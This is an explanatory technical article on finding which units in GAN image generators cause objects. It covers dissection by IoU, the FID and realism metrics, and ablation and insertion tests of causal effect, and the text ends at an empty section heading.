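# Finding which units in a GAN generator control what it draws

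## How a GAN generator builds an image, and what it means for a unit to control a feature

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN) in 2014. It is a pair of neural networks that learn to make images by competing. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real photographs, and training uses its output to improve the generator.

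The generators in the main experiments on this topic learned from photographs of churches, kitchens or living rooms, with no labels for the objects in them. Yet some of the numbers inside a trained generator rise and fall with the trees, doors and tables in its output. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) asked in *GAN Dissection* whether these numbers cause the objects or only correlate with them. Researchers have studied that question ever since, because a number can track trees closely without helping to produce them.

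In its original form, GAN training is a game over a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here x is a real photograph, z is the latent vector (the random list of numbers from which the generator G starts), and D gives the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to increase this quantity and the generator's weights to decrease it. The two are in equilibrium when generated images have the same distribution as real ones. Many later GANs use other loss functions but still train the two networks against each other. Engineers discard the discriminator after training, as Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) explain in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, so what follows concerns only the generator.

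### From 512 random numbers to a picture

Most of the early experiments use the Progressive GAN from that 2017 paper. It is called progressive because the generator starts by making images of 4 by 4 pixels, and the trainers then add layers that double the resolution step by step. The older layers keep learning as new ones are added.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) analyze a finished generator in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. The generator takes a latent vector of 512 numbers, sampled from a Gaussian distribution, and passes it through 15 convolutional layers.

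| Layer | Units | Size of each unit's map | Neurons in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer at the start | 512 | 4 × 4 | 8,192 |
| layer4 | 512 | 8 × 8 | 32,768 |
| layer5 | 512 | 16 × 16 | 131,072 |
| layer14 | 32 | 256 × 256 | 2,097,152 |
| layer15 (the image) | 3 colour channels | 256 × 256 | 196,608 |

A unit is one channel of a layer and consists of a two-dimensional map of activations. A neuron is one position in that map, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. In layer4, a unit has 64 neurons, each corresponding roughly to a 32-by-32-pixel block of the final image. Setting a neuron to zero removes one kind of signal from one place in the image, and setting the whole unit to zero removes that signal everywhere. Some methods in this literature rank units and others rank neurons, so their scores are not directly comparable.

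To compute a neuron's activation, the network takes the activations of all the units in the previous layer around the same position, multiplies them by learned weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function. Units are natural to study because each one uses the same weights at every position in its map, so it responds to the same combination of incoming signals wherever that combination appears in the picture.

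After each convolution, the Progressive GAN also divides every activation by the root mean square of all the activations at the same position, which stops them from growing out of control during training. If one activation is very large, the others at that position shrink, so changing a single unit can alter the scale of many activations in the next layer.

*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) introduced StyleGAN2, which passes the latent vector through a separate mapping network and feeds the result to every layer instead of only the first. In each layer, this result sets the style channels, which are numbers that each scale one feature channel up or down across the whole image.

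Systems built on diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps, have replaced GANs as the leading image generators. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, finds that GANs follow written prompts less well than diffusion-based systems but are still useful where speed or fine control through the latent vector matters more. GANs are faster because they need only one pass through the network, while diffusion models often need tens to hundreds, according to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026).

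On image quality alone, the gap between GANs and diffusion models is small. A common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. The GAN in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) scored 1.56 in one pass on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels. The best diffusion model in the paper's comparison scored 1.13, using 250 steps with two network evaluations each. The two-stage method in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) has since lowered the one-step record to 1.19.

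Adversarial training is also still used to speed up diffusion models. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) used a single adversarial loss to turn a pretrained text-to-image diffusion model into a one-step generator, which scored better on FID than the original many-step model.

Hyun and colleagues studied GAN generators that produce an intermediate image at several stages, with a discriminator evaluating each one separately. The distance from an intermediate image to the final one was often more than 0.8 times the magnitude of the final image, and it tended to grow during training, so later stages were substantially rewriting the picture. Their networks are transformers, not Progressive GANs, so the figure does not carry over, but the result gives some reason not to treat an early layer as a rough draft that later layers fill with detail.

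### Activation is not detection

Much of the vocabulary for describing units comes from image classifiers, which take a picture as input, so a unit can respond to an airplane that is already there. A generator instead produces the picture as output. Bau and colleagues give the example of a generator of kitchen images whose unit 381 activates where lamp shades appear. The unit is part of the computation that produces the image, so it cannot be detecting lamp shades in an image that doesn't exist yet.

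A unit's activation can match a feature in the image without causing that feature, even though the unit is computed before the image. In their 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues split the generator at a chosen layer. The first part turns the latent vector z into the layer's activations, r = h(z), and the second turns those activations into the image, x = f(r). Since f receives nothing else, r must contain everything needed to draw the image. But every unit in r depends on the same z. If a certain z leads to a tree on the left of a church, the activations of many units may match the tree because they also depend on z, even if f hardly uses those units.

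"Strong activation" itself covers several different things:

- **A high value.** The neuron outputs a large number, or the unit's map has a high peak. What counts as large needs a standard. One option is to compare the unit with other units, another is to compare it with its own usual range. Bau and colleagues took the second course and set each unit's threshold at its own top 1% of activations. Every unit is then "highly active" equally often by construction, however small its numbers are beside its neighbours'.
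- **Activation in the right place.** The high part of the map falls where the object appears. Researchers usually score this by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area.
- **Frequent activation.** The unit or neuron passes some threshold in a large share of images.

The size of a unit's values does not determine how closely the unit matches an object. One unit might put out large values everywhere in every image and match no object, while another stays near zero except in the rare image of a church with a visible door, where the area it is active in closely fits the door.

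A unit's causal contribution is the change in the output when someone changes the unit and leaves the other activations in that layer as they were, so it can't be measured just by watching the network run. The change can be an ablation, which forces the chosen activations to zero or scales them down, or an insertion, which forces them to a high fixed value. In either case, the experimenter runs f again on the altered activations and compares the two images. The average causal effect (ACE) combines both kinds of change. It is the difference between how much of an object appears with the units forced on and how much appears with them forced off. The result depends on what the experimenter measures in the image, which value replaces the original one, and which other units change at the same time.

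### A toy example

Suppose four activations determine a score y for how much tree a picture contains:

y = 0·a1 + 2·a2 + 2·max(a3, a4)

In one image the activations are 9, 1, 3 and 3, so y = 0 + 2 + 6 = 8. Setting activations to zero gives the following results.

| Removed | New score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 8 | 0 |
| a2 | 6 | 2 |
| a3 | 8 | 0 |
| a4 | 8 | 0 |
| a3 and a4 | 2 | 6 |

Ranking by activation puts a1 far ahead, but a1 has no effect on the score because the formula multiplies it by zero. The weakest activation, a2, supplies a quarter of the score.

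Units a3 and a4 are harder to assess because ablating them one at a time is misleading. Either can substitute for the other, so removing just one doesn't lower the score, even though together they supply most of the tree. A researcher who ablated the four units one at a time would see the score drop by 0, 2, 0 and 0, and would name a2 as the tree unit. Insertion would reveal a3's effect, since forcing it up to 10 raises the score to 22. If the formula took the smaller of a3 and a4 instead of the larger, single ablations would overstate the units' effects. Removing either would lower the score by 6, and the separate drops would add up to 14 on a score of only 8.

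Testing units in groups is the obvious remedy, but there are too many groups to test them all. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and roughly 4 × 10^35 sets of twenty. Any practical method needs a rule for choosing which sets to try, and choosing by activation takes the least computation.

Real generators show signs of both problems. Bau and colleagues found in 2018 that objects tend to depend on more than one unit. In the 2020 kitchen generator, unit 314 activates more strongly when the picture contains a large window, but the generator also draws large windows when the unit's activation is low, which suggests that other units can produce them.

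Most images from the original StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, contain a blob that looks like a water droplet. Karras and colleagues traced it to an intense local spike in all of the generator's feature maps from 64 by 64 resolution upwards. StyleGAN normalized each map using that map's own mean and variance. The researchers hypothesized that a large enough spike dominates those statistics and so sets the strength of the signal everywhere else in the map, and the droplets did vanish when they removed the normalization step. The rare images without a droplet, perhaps 0.1% of them, were severely corrupted. The spike was therefore important mostly for its effect on the rest of the picture, but someone who looked only at where the activation was strongest would have concluded that it just drew a blob.

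### Scoring the images that come out

Counting tree pixels works for trees. For visual defects, or for the general quality of the output after an ablation, experimenters need some measure of realism, and the usual one is FID. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) defined it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*. They passed the training images and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and recorded the activations of a late layer. For each collection they computed the mean and the covariance of those features, written m and C for the generated images and m_w and C_w for the real ones. Then

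$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows when the average image is wrong, and the second grows when the images vary in the wrong way or by the wrong amount. When Heusel and colleagues damaged face photographs with noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls, FID rose steadily with the amount of damage.

FID cannot score a single image, because it compares two populations and one image has no covariance. A good FID also doesn't guarantee that most of the images are sound. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) showed two StyleGAN set-ups with almost equal FIDs, although one made high-quality faces with limited variety and the other made varied faces that were nearly all poor. A fall in FID after an ablation may therefore mean fewer broken images, more variety,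 or both.

Their alternative measures image quality and variety separately. They place 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images in the feature space of another classifier, VGG-16, and draw a sphere around each real image, just large enough to reach its third-nearest real neighbour. Together the spheres approximate the region of realistic images. Precision, which tracks quality, is the share of generated images that fall inside this region. Recall, which tracks how much of the real variety the generator can reproduce, is the share of real images that fall inside a region built the same way from the generated images.

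The realism score extends precision to individual images. To score a generated image, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues divide the radius of each real image's sphere by the distance between that real image and the generated one, then keep the highest result. For a sphere of radius 10, a generated image at distance 8 gets 1.25 and one at distance 20 gets 0.5. A score of 1 or more means the image is inside at least one sphere. Very isolated real images have spheres so large that almost any image would fall inside them, so the half of the spheres with the largest radii are discarded before scoring.

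All these measures are affected by the biases of the classifier used to compute them. Karras and colleagues showed in their StyleGAN2 work that generators with the same FID, precision and recall can produce images of visibly different quality. They attributed this to classifiers relying more on texture than shape, which would give a misshapen cat with convincing fur a good score.

The realism score has another bias that affects its use in finding faulty units. Low-scoring StyleGAN faces often contained hats, microphones or unusual backgrounds, which are hard for the generator to render. A unit that helps draw hats could therefore get a poor average score simply because of the images in which it is active.

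## Matching units to objects by where they activate

To find units that might control an object, Bau and colleagues first looked for units that are active where the object appears. This step, which they call dissection, leaves the generator unchanged and needs only generated images, the activations that produced them, and a segmentation network to label the images' pixels.

For one unit and one kind of object, say trees, the procedure is as follows:

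1. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image. In layer4 of a Progressive GAN, this stretches an 8 by 8 map over 256 by 256 pixels.
2. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold. This is the unit's mask.
3. Run the segmentation network on the image and mark every pixel that it labels as tree. This is the object's mask.
4. Compute the IoU of the two masks over many images.

In symbols, for unit u and object class c:

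$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)|}$$

Here r_u with the arrow is the enlarged map, t is the threshold, s_c(x) is the object's mask in image x, and the vertical bars count pixels. The numerator is the average overlap and the denominator is the average combined area, both taken over all images.

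Suppose that in one image the unit's mask covers 100 pixels, the trees cover 150, and the two share 60. Together they cover 100 + 150 − 60 = 190 pixels, so the IoU is 60/190, or 0.32. If a second image has no trees but the unit's mask covers 60 pixels in it, the overlap stays at 60, the combined area rises to 250, and the IoU falls to 0.24. Activity outside the trees therefore lowers a unit's IoU, whether or not the image contains trees.

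In the first image, 60% of the unit's mask is on trees and the mask covers 40% of the trees, yet the IoU is only 0.32. Two masks of equal size that share half their pixels have an IoU of 0.33. In 2018, a unit had to score above 0.05 to count as a match. At that threshold, two masks of equal size share just under a tenth of their pixels.

### Two rules for the threshold

In 2018 the threshold depended on both the unit and the object. Using a separate set of images, Bau and colleagues chose the value that maximized the information quality ratio:

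$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r_u^{\uparrow} > t;\; s_c(x))}{H(r_u^{\uparrow} > t,\; s_c(x))}$$

I is the mutual information, which is how much knowing whether a pixel is in one mask reduces the uncertainty about whether it is in the other. H is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio I/H is 0 when the masks are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other.

Maximizing the IoU directly would favour very large masks. If walls fill 40% of the pixels, a mask that covers every image completely has an IoU of 0.4 with walls, but its information quality ratio is 0 because it contains no information about where the walls are.

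The 2020 rule keeps the top 1% of a unit's own activations, so it depends only on the unit. This is simpler, and one mask per unit is enough for comparison with all 1,825 concepts in the study. However, it limits the IoU for large objects. If an object covers 10% of the pixels, a mask covering 1% can overlap at most a tenth of it, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.10. For an object covering 25%, the limit is 0.04, the 2020 paper's cutoff for a match. No unit could have matched a wall or floor that fills more than a quarter of the pixels, however closely the unit's activations followed that surface.

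Scores from the two papers are therefore on different scales. Under the 2020 rule, a unit could reach a score of 0.34 only for an object covering less than about 3% of the pixels.

### What the matching found

That figure of 0.34 is for unit 65 in layer3 of a dining-room generator, a unit that matches tables. The tables in the images where it activates most strongly differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit does not follow one fixed pattern of pixels. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In layer4 of a living-room generator, 65 of 512 units matched sofas, but we can't tell from a match alone which of them the generator uses to draw a sofa.

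In layer5 of the kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues reported 19 units that matched whole objects, 41 that matched parts of objects, one that matched a material and six that matched colours. The list of available labels has 335 objects and 1,452 parts, mostly because the researchers split every object into a top, bottom, left and right half. But this imbalance can't fully explain why more units matched parts than objects, since the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, scored against the same labels, matched 51 kinds of object and only 22 kinds of part.

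Better generators had more matched units. In 2018 the researchers compared three versions of the Progressive GAN. Giving the discriminator statistics about the variety within each batch of images raised the number of different concepts with a matching unit by more than 40%. Adding normalization of activations at each position raised the number of matched units by 19%. The number of matched units also grew during training.

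Others have since repeated the procedure on different generators. *Quality Metric Guided Portrait Line Drawing Generation from Unpaired Training Data* (2022) reports 594 interpretable units among the 5,505 in a generator of portrait drawings. Its examples range from an eye unit with an IoU of 0.41 to a nose unit with an IoU of 0.05. The nose unit gets the same kind of label as the eye unit, even though its match is very loose.

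All these scores depend on the accuracy of the segmentation network. Tested against reference labels, the network in the 2020 study had a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. It does worse on unrealistic images. In distorted bedrooms from an older GAN, dissection matched units to sky, ground and buildings. Bau and colleagues removed many of these matches by leaving out the units whose top-activating images were the least realistic.

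### Do people give the units the same names?

Five to nine paid online workers labeled each of the 512 units in layer4 of the living-room generator. They looked at the images that activated the unit most, with the active region highlighted, and described that region in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word.

Dissection gave 154 of those 201 units a label with an IoU above 0.05. For 104 units, the label matched the workers' word, and most of the other labels were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". In a second round, most raters judged 149 of the 154 labels accurate.

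For the other 47 units, people agreed on a name but dissection found no confident label. Sometimes the segmentation network had no label for the concept. Unit 11, for example, activates on the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures.

The five labels that raters rejected may not be errors, because the raters saw only 20 images for each unit, while dissection used 1,000. One of the five units looked like a sofa unit in its 20 strongest images, but over the whole sample it was active mostly on ceilings, so the automatic label described its usual behaviour better than the raters did.

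The 97% agreement applies only to units that people could name consistently, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of any labels that dissection assigned to the other 311 units.

Looking only at the images that activate a unit most strongly has a more general flaw. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates it with a unit that is active for two dogs and a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. All three images that activate the unit show both a pet and an animal, so a person who sees only those images has no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal". IoU also counts the animals for which the unit is inactive, so it is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

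They then tested 18 measures by adding false labels at random until twice as many inputs were labeled with the concept. A sound measure should then give a lower score. IoU fell for 99.8% of units, while the share of strongly activating inputs labeled with the concept fell for none. IoU was one of five measures that passed both this test and one in which they deleted half of the correct labels.

They tested units from image classifiers and language models, so the percentages may not carry over to GANs. They also found that reducing activations to "above" or "below" a threshold makes it harder to tell right labels from wrong ones. On units whose correct label they already knew, ordinary correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 at this task, and IoU scored 0.81.

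### Where in the generator the matches are

In a living-room Progressive GAN with 14 internal layers, Bau and colleagues found almost no object units in the first layer, except for two that tended to activate on ceilings. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts, while from layer 10 onwards units mostly matched edges, colours and materials. In the kitchen generator, the number of matched objects and parts peaked at layer 5. In the image classifier from the 2020 study, matches to whole objects peaked at the last convolutional layer.

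A reader could take these counts to mean that the middle layers make the objects and the first layer hardly matters. But the layers of a Progressive GAN form a chain:

$$x = f_{15}(f_{14}(\dots f_2(f_1(z))))$$

Each layer receives only the output of the one before it. Setting all of the first layer, layer5 or layer12 to zero would therefore make the generator draw the same picture whatever the latent vector was. Every layer is indispensable, so the number of matched units in a layer doesn't measure how necessary that layer is.

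The first layer must already contain the information that layer4's 65 sofa units encode, because layer4 has no other source for it. In the first layer, that information is held in combinations of units that don't individually match sofas. The counts show where a feature is easiest to target. An experimenter can remove trees or add doors by changing about twenty units in layer4, but would have no such short list in layer1.

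In *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Xu and Zheng (2021) showed how much information single-unit matching misses. They enlarged the activation maps of all units in all layers, gave each unit one weight per object class, and summed the weighted maps for each class. They fitted the weights on 51,200 generated images to reproduce the labels of a segmentation network. For a Progressive GAN trained on churches, the weighted sum reached an IoU of 0.88 for buildings and 0.45 for trees, with a mean of 0.51 over six classes. A nonlinear model using the same activations reached a mean of 0.53.

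The activations can therefore locate an object well together even when every single unit has a low IoU. Xu and Zheng also trained each layer's part of the sum to segment the image by itself, and the most informative layers were often near the middle, as in dissection. The fitted weights show that an outside observer can recover the objects from the activations, but not that the generator's later layers combine the activations in the same way.

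### Changing a few layers at a time

A stronger test is to change the transformed copy of the latent vector that enters some layers and leave the other layers' copies unchanged. This is possible in StyleGAN but not in a Progressive GAN. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) ran such tests in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*.

They generated 500,000 scenes and ran existing classifiers on them to score features such as indoor lighting. For each feature they took the 2,000 highest-scoring and 2,000 lowest-scoring images and fitted a flat boundary between the two sets of latent vectors. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, n_i, is then a candidate for "more indoor lighting". To test it, they moved K = 1,000 latent vectors a fixed distance λ along it, generated the images again and measured how much the score rose:

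$$\Delta s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(F_i(G(z^k + \lambda n_i)) - F_i(G(z^k)),\; 0\big)$$

F_i is the classifier's score for feature i. In the single-layer experiments, they made the same kind of move in the transformed copy that enters the chosen layer.

The re-scoring step is necessary because a boundary can be accurate without giving any control. In a bedroom generator, even the least accurate boundary, the one for "railroad", sorted images correctly 72.3% of the time. The classifier gives bedrooms slightly different railroad scores, so a boundary can separate high scores from low ones even if no movement in the latent space will produce a railroad.

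The formula counts every fall in the score as zero, so random fluctuation alone gives a positive result. For example, changes of +0.2 and −0.2 average to 0.1 instead of 0. This makes the formula safer for comparing features or layers than for measuring control in absolute terms.

For a StyleGAN trained on images of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms, the scores divided the 14 layers into four groups. The researchers also showed altered images to 20 people and asked them which layers were best for changing each feature.

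| Layers, counting from 0 | What they control best | Share of answers choosing these layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Layout of the room | 95% |
| 2–5 | Objects typical of a type of room | 90% |
| 6–11 | Attributes such as lighting | 85% |
| 12–13 | Colour scheme | 75% |

Turning living rooms into bedrooms changed sofas into beds and pillows, while a lamp could stay where it was. Changing the indoor lighting at all layers also altered the furniture, but changing it only at layers 6 to 11 did not. At the first two layers, moving in any of the four directions (layout, objects, lighting or colour) changed only the layout. The effect of each direction therefore depended heavily on the layer where it was applied.

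In *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) found a similar order in a StyleGAN2 trained on 10,080 images of painted objects. Shape and illumination corresponded to layers 0 to 5, gloss to layer 6, painting style to layer 8 and colour to layers 9 to 15. They measured how much information each layer's input vector held about a known label after accounting for the other labels, and checked the pattern by altering the vectors and looking at the resulting images.

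For gloss, they also trained a linear model to predict it from the vectors of all layers, then shuffled one layer's vectors at a time. Shuffling layer 6 reduced the accuracy most, so its vectors hold information about gloss that the model could not get from the other layers. This test measures how much the linear model depends on each layer, and the generator may depend on different layers to draw a shiny surface.

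The object layers in StyleGAN are in roughly the same part of the network as the object units in the Progressive GAN. The match is only approximate because the architectures differ and Yang and colleagues changed the inputs to whole layers, not single units. Their grouping of layers also doesn't show how necessary each layer is. The last two layers adjust little besides colour, but all the information about the room still has to pass through them to reach the image.

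### Window unit 314

IoU is calculated from a unit's activations and the finished image, without any information about how later layers use the unit. Some researchers have still overinterpreted it. For example, *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis* (2020) says that IoU can reflect a unit's importance for generating a concept.

Dissection matched unit 314 in layer5 of the kitchen generator to parts of windows. Bau and colleagues took 800 generated kitchens in which windows filled more than 5% of the image and 800 in which they did not, and tried to tell them apart using only the unit's highest activation. Predicting a large window whenever that activation exceeded 8.03 was correct for 78.2% of the images, compared with 50% for guessing.

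The threshold misclassifies about 350 of the 1,600 images, including kitchens with large windows where the unit was inactive. The generator can therefore draw a window without a strong signal from unit 314, but the unit may still help draw windows in images where it is active. The 78.2% accuracy doesn't show whether it does, because the figure would be the same if the later layers gave the unit zero weight.

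## Switching sets of units off and on to test what they cause

The window test for unit 314 didn't change the generator, so it couldn't show what the unit causes. In the second half of their 2018 method, Bau and colleagues forced sets of units off and on and measured how the objects in the images changed.

In *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) uses "cause" in a narrow sense, testing only whether overriding a unit's output changes what the network does, not what causes what in the real world. Bau compares the test to a fable by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin about a man who loses the neurons that stand for his mother. The man can't describe her, but he still talks about the red dress she wore. A generator produces a whole picture each time it runs, so an experimenter who switches units off can see which objects have vanished and which remain.

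### The ablated image, the inserted image and the difference

Let U be a set of units and P a set of positions in their maps. The experimenter overrides the neurons of U at P and leaves every other neuron in the layer as it was. With f standing for the later layers, as before, the original image x, the ablated image x_a and the inserted image x_i are

$$x = f(r_{U,P},\; r_{\overline{U,P}}) \qquad x_a = f(0,\; r_{\overline{U,P}}) \qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\overline{U,P}})$$

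The bar marks the units outside the chosen set U. The constant k holds a high value for each unit, and it depends on the kind of object being tested. All three images start from the same latent vector, so any difference between them comes from the overridden units. Bau and colleagues count an object as caused by U if it appears in the inserted image and disappears from the ablated one.

In practice objects grow and shrink more often than they appear or vanish outright, so the researchers measure the average causal effect (ACE):

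$$\delta_{U \to c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]}{\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x)]}$$

Here s_c is the presence of object c at P according to the segmentation network, and the averages are over latent vectors and positions. The denominator is how common the object is in unaltered images.

Suppose trees normally fill 20% of the pixels. Forcing a certain set of units on raises this to 30%, and forcing the same set off lowers it to 8%. The raw effect is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. Dividing by 0.20 gives a normalized effect of 1.1, so the difference in tree area between the two altered images is slightly larger than the area trees normally fill.

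Dividing by the object's normal share of the pixels makes rare and common objects comparable. If doors normally fill 1% of the pixels, and switching a set of door units off and on moves that share between 0.7% and 1.8%, the raw effect is only 0.011, but the normalized effect is again 1.1.

It also magnifies some errors of the segmentation network. If the network wrongly labels an extra 0.2% of the pixels in the inserted images as door, the door score rises by 0.2, while the same error for trees would raise the tree score by only 0.01. An error that affects all the images equally does less harm. If the network missed a fifth of the trees in every image, the tree score would still be 1.1, because the numerator and the denominator would shrink by the same proportion. But interventions can make images look unusual, so the network's errors may well differ between the altered and the original images.

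ACE also adds two effects that can occur separately. The three sets of units below have the same ACE in a generator whose images are normally 20% tree.

| Set | Trees after ablation | Trees after insertion | Normalized ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 30% | 1.1 |
| B | 20% | 42% | 1.1 |
| C | 0% | 22% | 1.1 |

Switching off set B leaves the generator's usual trees in place, while forcing it on adds many more. Switching off set C removes all the trees, but forcing it on adds hardly any. Set C is therefore better for erasing trees and set B for adding them. ACE alone doesn't distinguish the two sets because it combines both effects. Bau and colleagues mostly report the effects of ablation and insertion separately for particular objects, but the search that picks the units uses the combined score.

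### Searching for twenty units

Testing every set of twenty units in a layer of 512 would take about 10^22 years at a million sets per second. Ablating one unit at a time misses units that can substitute for each other.

Bau and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no choice with a sliding scale. Each unit u gets a number α_u between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it. The partly ablated and partly inserted images are

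$$x'_a = f\big((1-\alpha) \odot r_{P},\; r_{\overline{P}}\big) \qquad x'_i = f\big(\alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha) \odot r_{P},\; r_{\overline{P}}\big)$$

where r_P now holds all the units at the chosen positions and ⊙ multiplies each unit by its own number. Take a unit with an activation of 4 and an insertion value of 10. At α = 0.25, partial ablation lowers its activation to 3 and partial insertion raises it to 5.5. At α = 0 neither image changes, and at α = 1 the interventions are the full ones.

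The search then looks for the values of α that minimize

$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \|\alpha\|_2$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second is a penalty on the overall size of the intervention, and λ sets how much it counts. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute the insertion constant k for the object.
2. Give each unit a starting α in proportion to its IoU with the object, so that the best-matching unit starts at 1.
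3. Draw some latent vectors and positions, generate the partly ablated and partly inserted images, and measure the object in both.
4. Adjust every α slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. Repeat steps 3 and 4.
5. Keep the twenty largest values of α and set the rest to zero.

Because the search adjusts all the units at once, it can find pairs that single ablations miss. Take the term 2·max(a3, a4) from the earlier toy example, with both activations at 3. If the search starts with α at 0.9 for a3 and 0.8 for a4, partial ablation leaves activations of 0.3 and 0.6. The score then depends on a4, so raising α for a4 lowers it. Once a4 falls below a3, raising α for a3 lowers the score. The search gradually moves both activations towards zero.

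Bau and colleagues added the penalty to get a minimal set of units, but this particular one doesn't favour small sets. For two interchangeable units, a full intervention on one gives a norm of 1, while half an intervention on each gives 0.71, so the penalty is lower when the intervention is spread over both. The final set has twenty units because the researchers kept that number for every object and every generator so that they could compare them. An object that depends on sixty units will therefore look harder to erase than one that depends on fifteen.

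An arbitrary high value for the insertion constant might be one that the units never produce, so Bau and colleagues used each unit's mean activation at positions where the object is present, weighted by how much of each position the object covers. If a unit's activation is 8 where a door covers the whole block of the image, 6 where it covers half and 2 where it covers a tenth, the weighted mean is (8 + 3 + 0.2) / 1.6 = 7, compared with an unweighted mean of 5.3.

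The choice of positions matters most for rare objects. In a church scene, most positions lie in sky, grass or trees, where no door will appear whatever the experimenter does to the door units, so a random sample would give the search little useful information. Half of the positions in each training batch therefore come from places where the object is present and ablation might remove it. The other half come from places where the object is absent but would appear if the experimenter set all the layer's units to k.

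The researchers used that selection only for the search. To measure the final effect, they ablated units over the whole image and inserted them at single positions sampled uniformly, including positions in the sky.

### Trees

Bau and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing units by switching off larger and larger sets of tree units in a generator of outdoor church scenes. They ranked the units once by IoU and once by the α values from the search. Trees shrank as the sets grew, while the buildings remained, and the sets chosen by α had a stronger effect than those chosen by IoU.

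This is some evidence that the best-matching units are not exactly the ones that contribute most. But the comparison favours the search, because the researchers judged the sets by causal effect, which the search had optimized. The search also started from the IoU values, so its success doesn't show that it could have found the units without them.

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues skipped the search and ablated the twenty units in layer4 with the highest IoU for trees. This removed 53.3% of the tree pixels, measured over 10,000 random images. Twenty units are about 4% of the layer, so ranking by IoU finds units that matter for drawing trees, although nearly half of the tree pixels remained.

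The 53.3% figure is for the whole set of twenty units. Dividing it by twenty wouldn't give each unit's share, because units can substitute for each other. On their project page, Bau and colleagues say that unit 365 "draws trees" and unit 43 "draws domes". This is convenient shorthand, but the evidence for control comes mainly from sets of twenty.

With the units set to zero, the images looked about as realistic as before, and the buildings in them did not shrink. General damage to the generator is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it would have spoiled the walls as well as the trees. However, zero is not a neutral value for every unit, so part of the change could come from giving the later layers an unusual input.

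Where a tree had stood in front of a church, the new image showed walls and windows. According to the 2020 paper, this suggests that the generator had computed details of the building that the tree then hid. In the thesis, Bau compares these walls to the mother's red dress in Lettvin's fable and concludes that the generator processes trees and buildings as separate objects.

A simpler possibility is that the layers after layer4, which run again once the tree signal is gone, fill the gap with whatever suits the surrounding wall. In that case, the hidden windows didn't exist anywhere in the network while the tree was there. A plausible wall would appear under either explanation, so seeing one doesn't show which is right. A more informative test would be to remove the same tree in several ways, for instance by ablating different sets of units, and check whether the same windows appear each time.

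### Picking units by activation alone

In a small student project, *An Analysis of "GAN Dissection"*, Gurnani and Wu chose units by a cruder rule than IoU. For each type of scene, they selected windows or chairs in 50 generated images and recorded which units were most active there. They then took the ten units that came up most often and forced them on at chosen places in ten new images.

| Object and scene | Images in which something like the object appeared |
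|---|---|
| Windows in conference rooms | 6 of 10 |
| Windows in churches | 2 of 10 |
| Chairs in dining rooms | 3 of 10, only parts such as legs and backs |
| Chairs in restaurants | 0 of 10 |

Even the successes in conference rooms were often just bright or white patches. In two of the restaurant images, the floor changed from carpet or tile to wood, and no chair appeared. Gurnani and Wu suggest this happened because most restaurant chairs are wooden. If so, the selected units were active at chairs but represented wood.

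The test is weak evidence because it covers only ten images per scene, judged by eye. It also uses ten units where Bau and colleagues used twenty, so the failures could come from choosing poor units or from using too few. Still, they are what one would expect if the list included units that are active in many places besides the object. The selection rule doesn't exclude such units, whereas IoU would give them a low score.

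### People, curtains, windows and chairs

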